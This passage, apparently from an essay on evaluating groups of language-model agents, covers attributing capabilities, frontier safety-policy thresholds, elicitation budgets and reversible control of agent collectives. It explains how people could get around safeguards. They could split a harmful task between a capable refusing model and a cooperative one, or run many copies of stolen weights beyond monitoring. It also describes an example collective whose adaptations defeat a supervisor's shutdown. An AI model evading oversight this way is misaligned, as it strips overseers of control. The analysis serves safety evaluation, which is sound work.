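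Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution to a problem that no monolithic single agent can solve. This is true of an agent that writes a million moves in one conversation. But a single thread could make three attempts at the first move, have the program count the votes, note the winning position, clear its window and move on to the next move. At each call it would read only the task and its own earlier output, and the chance of a perfect run would be the same. The thread would take about three times as long, because it would make its attempts one after another.

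By the definitions used here, the run combines selection with handoffs and contains no synergy. *LEAD* (2026) tests models on the same puzzle, and one of its baselines makes an isolated call for each move. The paper calls this "atomic decomposition" and does not suggest that a new agent makes each move.

The model's weights contributed more than its size might suggest, because voting could succeed only if the right move was the most common answer at each of the million moves. The hardest was move 10,241, which took 18 votes because in some calls the model treated the wrong end of a list as the top of a stack and chose the wrong disk.

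People supplied the strategy, which was the one models most often suggest themselves. Meyerson and colleagues accept that the run tests a model's ability to carry out a plan but not to find one. In a smaller experiment, copies of the same model also decided how to split up multiplication problems, voted on the splits and combined the partial answers. With enough votes, they solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

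The run shows that the model, together with the votes and the notes, has a capability that one ordinary call lacks. This capability covers tasks whose steps are easy and whose whole state fits in a short message. A single instance with the same program would also have it.

### Four tests

An evaluator who wants to know what a group's score depends on can change one thing at a time.

| Change | If the score stays about the same | If the score falls well short of the group's |
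|---|---|---|
| Replace the messages with irrelevant ones | The extra calls or the prompts produced the gain | The content of the messages matters |
| Use independent samples with the same budget | The weights and a selector are enough | The group gains from interaction, at least over this baseline |
| Give one instance all the evidence and all the roles | The task doesn't need several instances | Splitting the context, the evidence or the time helps |
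| Swap members for other models | The result comes mainly from the organisation | The result depends on the weights in those roles |

Irrelevant messages for a control condition are harder to write than they seem. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile debate, the placebo version used 48% more tokens than the real one. The same four candidates also appeared in every problem, so a message about another problem could still make a copy reconsider a candidate. A careful evaluator would match the token counts and use different candidate names in each problem. In the Hanoi run, the messages clearly matter, because a position from another moment in the puzzle would immediately ruin the solution.

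Whether a collective beats independent samples depends on what counts as independent. A million-move run beats any number of complete attempts, but a thread that keeps notes, which also counts as non-communicating, matches it. Comparing the run only with complete attempts would therefore give interaction too much credit. An evaluator who wants to claim synergy should include threads with notes among the baselines and give them the group's checkers and tools.

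One instance can take on all the roles by replaying every call exactly, with the same text in its window as in the original call. Xu and colleagues' theorem then gives the outcome in advance, apart from chance variation, so only the time taken needs measuring. The instance can also work through the roles in one conversation. That outcome has to be tested, because each role reads more than it would in the group. If the instance does worse this way, the evaluator should repeat the test with cleared windows before concluding that the job needs a group.

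Replacing a member with a fresh copy of the same model, given the same role and text, should change nothing, so this swap checks that the evaluator has recorded everything the member uses. Swapping in a different model is more informative. Feng and colleagues did something like this when they put the trained models back into the same debate. The group's score on MATH rose by 5.5 points, which shows how much depended on the members. For the Hanoi run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates for several models and found that some small ones were about as accurate on single moves as models built for reasoning, so changing the members would mostly have changed the price.

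### What the capability belongs to

The test results can support different views about what has the capability. On the weights-only view, the weights have it, because the same function produces every word of the output and the organisation is only one of the conditions in which that function runs. The fixed point rule favours this view whenever testers vary the scaffold and keep the weights the same. But the view makes the weights' abilities depend on arrangements that nobody has tried yet. It implies that GPT-4.1-mini could already make a million correct moves before anyone wrote the Hanoi program, although no test of the time would have revealed it.

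On the system-level view, the capability belongs to the organised group, because changing the organisation changes what the group can do. Jørgensen and colleagues, who treat some groups as single agents, point out that anything counts as an agent if every outcome satisfies its supposed goal equally. They therefore have to rule out trivial cases. The system-level view has the same problem, since every new prompt or idle extra member would create another system with its own abilities. The four tests help rule out such cases by showing which parts make a difference.

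On the question-relative view, what counts as having the capability depends on what somebody wants to know. Suppose a mathematician has two sessions left before the deadline and asks whether the model can prove the theorem that needs three lemmas. The answer is that thirty-one instances passing lemmas to a writer probably can, and separate instances can't. If the mathematician has a month, the useful answer is that the model can do it with a checker and a notebook, and the number of instances matters only for convenience.

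The question-relative view fits these cases best. It also shows what is wrong with the fourth premise, which assumes that an organisation needs a group to carry it out. Often one instance can do so, and the capability then belongs to the weights and the organisation together. The capability belongs to the collective only if the task has a condition that one instance can't meet by doing the work in sequence, such as a deadline or files that have to stay in different places.

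None of the comparisons described so far clearly shows copies of one model doing a task that a single instance could not do with notes, the same tools and enough time. Many evaluators never ran that single-instance baseline, so such a task may already exist. The weights-only view would be closer to the truth if models began to set up the roles, checks and notes themselves whenever a task needed them, because the weights could then produce the organisation too.

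## What the question changes in safety evaluation

Developers of the most capable models have published safety policies under which their duties depend on what a model can do. Most of these policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on whether testers examine one instance, an instance with tools or a large group, and on how many attempts they allow. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists seven developers whose policies address *elicitation*, which means bringing out a model's full abilities in a test.

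### What has to reach the threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path, so it attributes capabilities to the model. But Google's testers also try to add suitable scaffolds and extra computation, so that they measure the systems people will probably build with the model. This is close to treating whatever the weights can do in a favourable scaffold as a capability of the weights themselves.

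Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mostly attaches its thresholds to "AI systems", without specifying how many instances a system may contain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) usually refers to "the model", but one way to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity requires a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model at this level, and specified that it could do this "with the right tools and access".

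The thresholds for automating AI research come closest to treating a collective as the bearer.

| Developer | What the AI has to do | Limit on cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| Google | All the work of any of its teams that improve AI capabilities | Roughly the cost of the team |
| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and research engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | At most five times the cost of the staff, or twice the usual rate of progress |
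| OpenAI | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model much faster | A fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

One instance can't do the work of hundreds of people in the same time, so replacing a whole research staff takes many instances. None of the developers specifies how many. Anthropic doesn't need to, because its cost limit works as a budget. If the staff cost \$100 million a year, any arrangement of instances that does their work for up to \$500 million counts.

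Whether a capability is attributed to a model or to a larger system has already affected how Google plans to protect its weights. Following a security scale from the research organisation RAND, Google recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development and level 4 for models that can automate a research team. One reason it gives for recommending only level 3 for the first group is that it expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". In that case, someone who stole only the weights would gain less.

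This argument depends on how hard the rest of the system is to rebuild. Google's workflows may include internal data, tools and experienced staff, which would be hard to copy. But Carlini's sixteen compiler-writing agents coordinated through text files in a shared folder. When the scaffold is that simple, someone who steals the weights gets nearly all of the capability.

Legislators have also drawn on company policies, which according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) covers the risks of cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

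The laws decide which models they cover partly by training compute. California's law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ has capabilities that call for extra duties. A model's training compute is the same whether a user runs one copy or a million.

### When the number of copies matters

Running more copies of a model can increase harm without changing its evaluation scores. Suppose a model persuades one person in 500 to hand over money in a fraudulent phone call. In a test with 100 volunteers, it would have an 82% chance of persuading no one. One instance making 50 calls a day would find a victim every ten days on average, while 10,000 instances calling at the same rate would find about 1,000 victims a day.

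Developers account for scale in several places. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation requires additional expected harm "at severe scale", so an evaluator has to combine the success rate with the number of people a user could plausibly reach. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Anthropic uses the heading "Capability or usage threshold" for its list, and its regular risk reports must cover any model it uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

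Scale also matters when developers choose safeguards. Google considers how widely it will deploy a model, since a small private deployment may pose much less risk than a public one. OpenAI may argue that its monitors will catch malicious users before they do harm on an unacceptable scale. Such monitoring can add substantially to compute use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra adds about 20% in compute.

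Account limits and monitoring work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. Someone who has the weights can run as many copies as their hardware allows.

### When a rare success is enough

In Brown and colleagues' test on real software bugs, one model scored more than three times as high as it did with a single attempt when it had 250 attempts at each bug and any success counted. The higher score is the relevant one for a user who can easily check whether a fix works. It is also the relevant one for someone looking for flaws to exploit, who can try each candidate attack on their own copy of the program, where failures have no consequences.

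A run of failures in a test can therefore be much less reassuring than it looks. If a model with success rate $p$ fails $n$ independent attempts at a task, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05.$$

A user who makes $N$ attempts and has a perfect verifier then succeeds with a probability of at most

$$1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; 1-0.05^{N/n}.$$

Suppose the user can make 1,000 attempts. After 100 failures in the test, the user might still be almost certain to succeed. After 1,000 failures, the user's chance of success could be as high as 95%, and after 10,000 it could be as high as 26%. To show that it is below 10%, the evaluator needs about 28,000 failures, about 28 times as many attempts as the user can make.

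Such tests quickly become too expensive. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons involves a team with millions of dollars. If each attempt at some task cost \$2, one million dollars would buy 500,000 attempts. An evaluator who saw only failures would have to spend about \$28 million on that task to rule out a more than 10% chance that at least one of those 500,000 attempts would succeed.

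An evaluator can save money by testing the steps of a task separately, because successes on single steps are common enough to count. Suppose a task has four steps, and the model gets each right 5% of the time. It completes the task about six times in a million, so a user who can check only the final result needs about 480,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success. A user who can check every step needs 86 attempts at each step for the same chance. The evaluator therefore has to find out which partial results a user could check, as well as how often the model completes the task.

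Selection is less useful to an attacker when checking is slow or failures are visible. If each candidate needs weeks of laboratory work, laboratory capacity limits the number of attempts long before the computing budget does. A failed attack on a live system may alert its owner. The same low success rate is therefore more reassuring for these tasks than for tasks where checking is fast and failures go unnoticed.

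Developers acknowledge part of the problem. OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds available, the highest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" because scaffolds keep improving. Google notes that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than its own testers do, and says its evaluations should allow for this. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself, so it also uses its own rate of progress as evidence.

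Neither company specifies a number of attempts or a token budget when it describes its testing. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. This leaves room for judgement, but two evaluators could follow the same policy, use budgets that differ a hundredfold, and reach opposite conclusions about the same weights. Publishing the budget with each result would at least let readers compare it with what an attacker could spend.

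### When a group passes and its members don't

Some risk researchers worry about capabilities that appear only in groups. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that several simpler systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose capabilities and goals differ from those of its members. They also cite work on how agents with harmless individual capabilities could together override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

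*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes in its list of failures to guard against populations of agents that acquire "collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses". It distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an agreed set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation that governs all the agents can test the whole group before using it, but nobody can do this on the open internet because nobody knows in advance which agents will meet. The report also treats methods for evaluating groups as a gap that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

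Meertens and colleagues want evaluations that work at any scale, so that testers don't have to assume beforehand whether the parts or the whole will matter. This is sensible but requires a lot of testing. Ten models can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and varying their roles, message routes or numbers of copies adds more cases.

In comparisons at equal budgets, few groups clearly beat instances that don't communicate. This suggests that an evaluator with limited money, when testing copies of one model, will often learn more from repeated attempts with a good checker, or from one instance that thinks for a long time and keeps notes, than from a debate. The main exception is work that divides naturally into parts.

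These results don't make a group less dangerous than its score suggests, because an attacker cares about success, whether or not it comes from synergy. If a group and a vote with the same budget both succeed 60% of the time, the group has shown no synergy, but both are far more capable than an instance that succeeds 10% of the time in an ordinary test. Equal-budget comparisons help evaluators choose a method of elicitation, but they shouldn't be a reason to ignore the extra computation.

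They also leave out an important reason to combine models, which is to get around safeguards. One model may have the skill for part of a harmful task but refuse the whole task, while another would cooperate but lacks the skill. Someone might use both even if the capable model could do the whole task more cheaply alone. Testing a model's refusals one request at a time can miss this, because each request may look harmless. The relevant baseline here is what the same person could do with each model separately, with its safeguards in place.

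The cause of a group's success also affects which safeguards will work. If the group scores just as well when an evaluator replaces its messages with irrelevant ones, blocking communication between the agents won't help. If one instance with notes does as well as the group, limiting the number of instances will mostly slow the work down.

### Taking a capability back

A safeguard that works when tested may stop working later if the group keeps learning after deployment. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, propose that developers build *reversible* collectives, in which an authorised supervisor can withdraw the group's ability to produce a specified effect, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and later restore useful cooperation.

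Their example is a delivery system in which planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send vehicles and repair agents maintain communications. At first, every delivery needs a fresh route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Then the checkers start keeping verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore broken connections. Deliveries get faster and nobody breaks a rule. But the next time the supervisor tries to close a region, a checker passes an old route through a repaired connection, and vehicles keep going in. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer closes the region.

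Han and Boyle count an intervention as feasible if the supervisor is allowed and able to carry it out and it meets two conditions:

$$r \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad s \ge u.$$

Here $r$ is the worst-case probability of the prohibited effect under the intervention, given a stated list of ways the agents might adapt, and $s$ is how much useful work continues. The limits $\epsilon$ and $u$ are a risk ceiling and a service floor. Both $r$ and $s$ can change as the agents learn, and control survives the group's growth if at least one feasible intervention exists at every step. With invented figures, a risk ceiling of 1% and a service floor of 80%, the delivery system might look like this:

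| Intervention | Risk | Service | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withholding routes, afterwards | 40% | 95% | No |
| A gate that checks current permission before each departure | 0.5% | 90% | Yes |
| Shutting everything down | 0% | 0% | No |

The supervisor therefore needs a working gate before the old method fails, which Han and Boyle call a control handoff. Repairs that agents propose should also need approval, since a repair agent can't tell a deliberately cut connection from a broken one. Han and Boyle suggest separating the right to stop from the right to restart, because stopping in an emergency needs less evidence than restarting.

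They offer a research agenda but no experiments. The hardest part is probably listing the adaptations, since the risk figure covers only the ones that somebody thought of. Records can also be incomplete. If nobody logged that a dispatcher had passed on its permission, the gate may still work, but the supervisor has no grounds for relying on it.

Which interventions work depends on whether a single instance has the capability or only a group does. Cutting the messages between agents removes a capability only if the task needs a group, and a single instance with a notebook would be unaffected. A gate controls the effect itself, so it stops both single instances and groups, but it protects only the system where it is installed. Han and Boyle leave open how partial restrictions could add up when agents belong to several organisations, and anyone with a copy of the weights can build a new collective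 without a gate.
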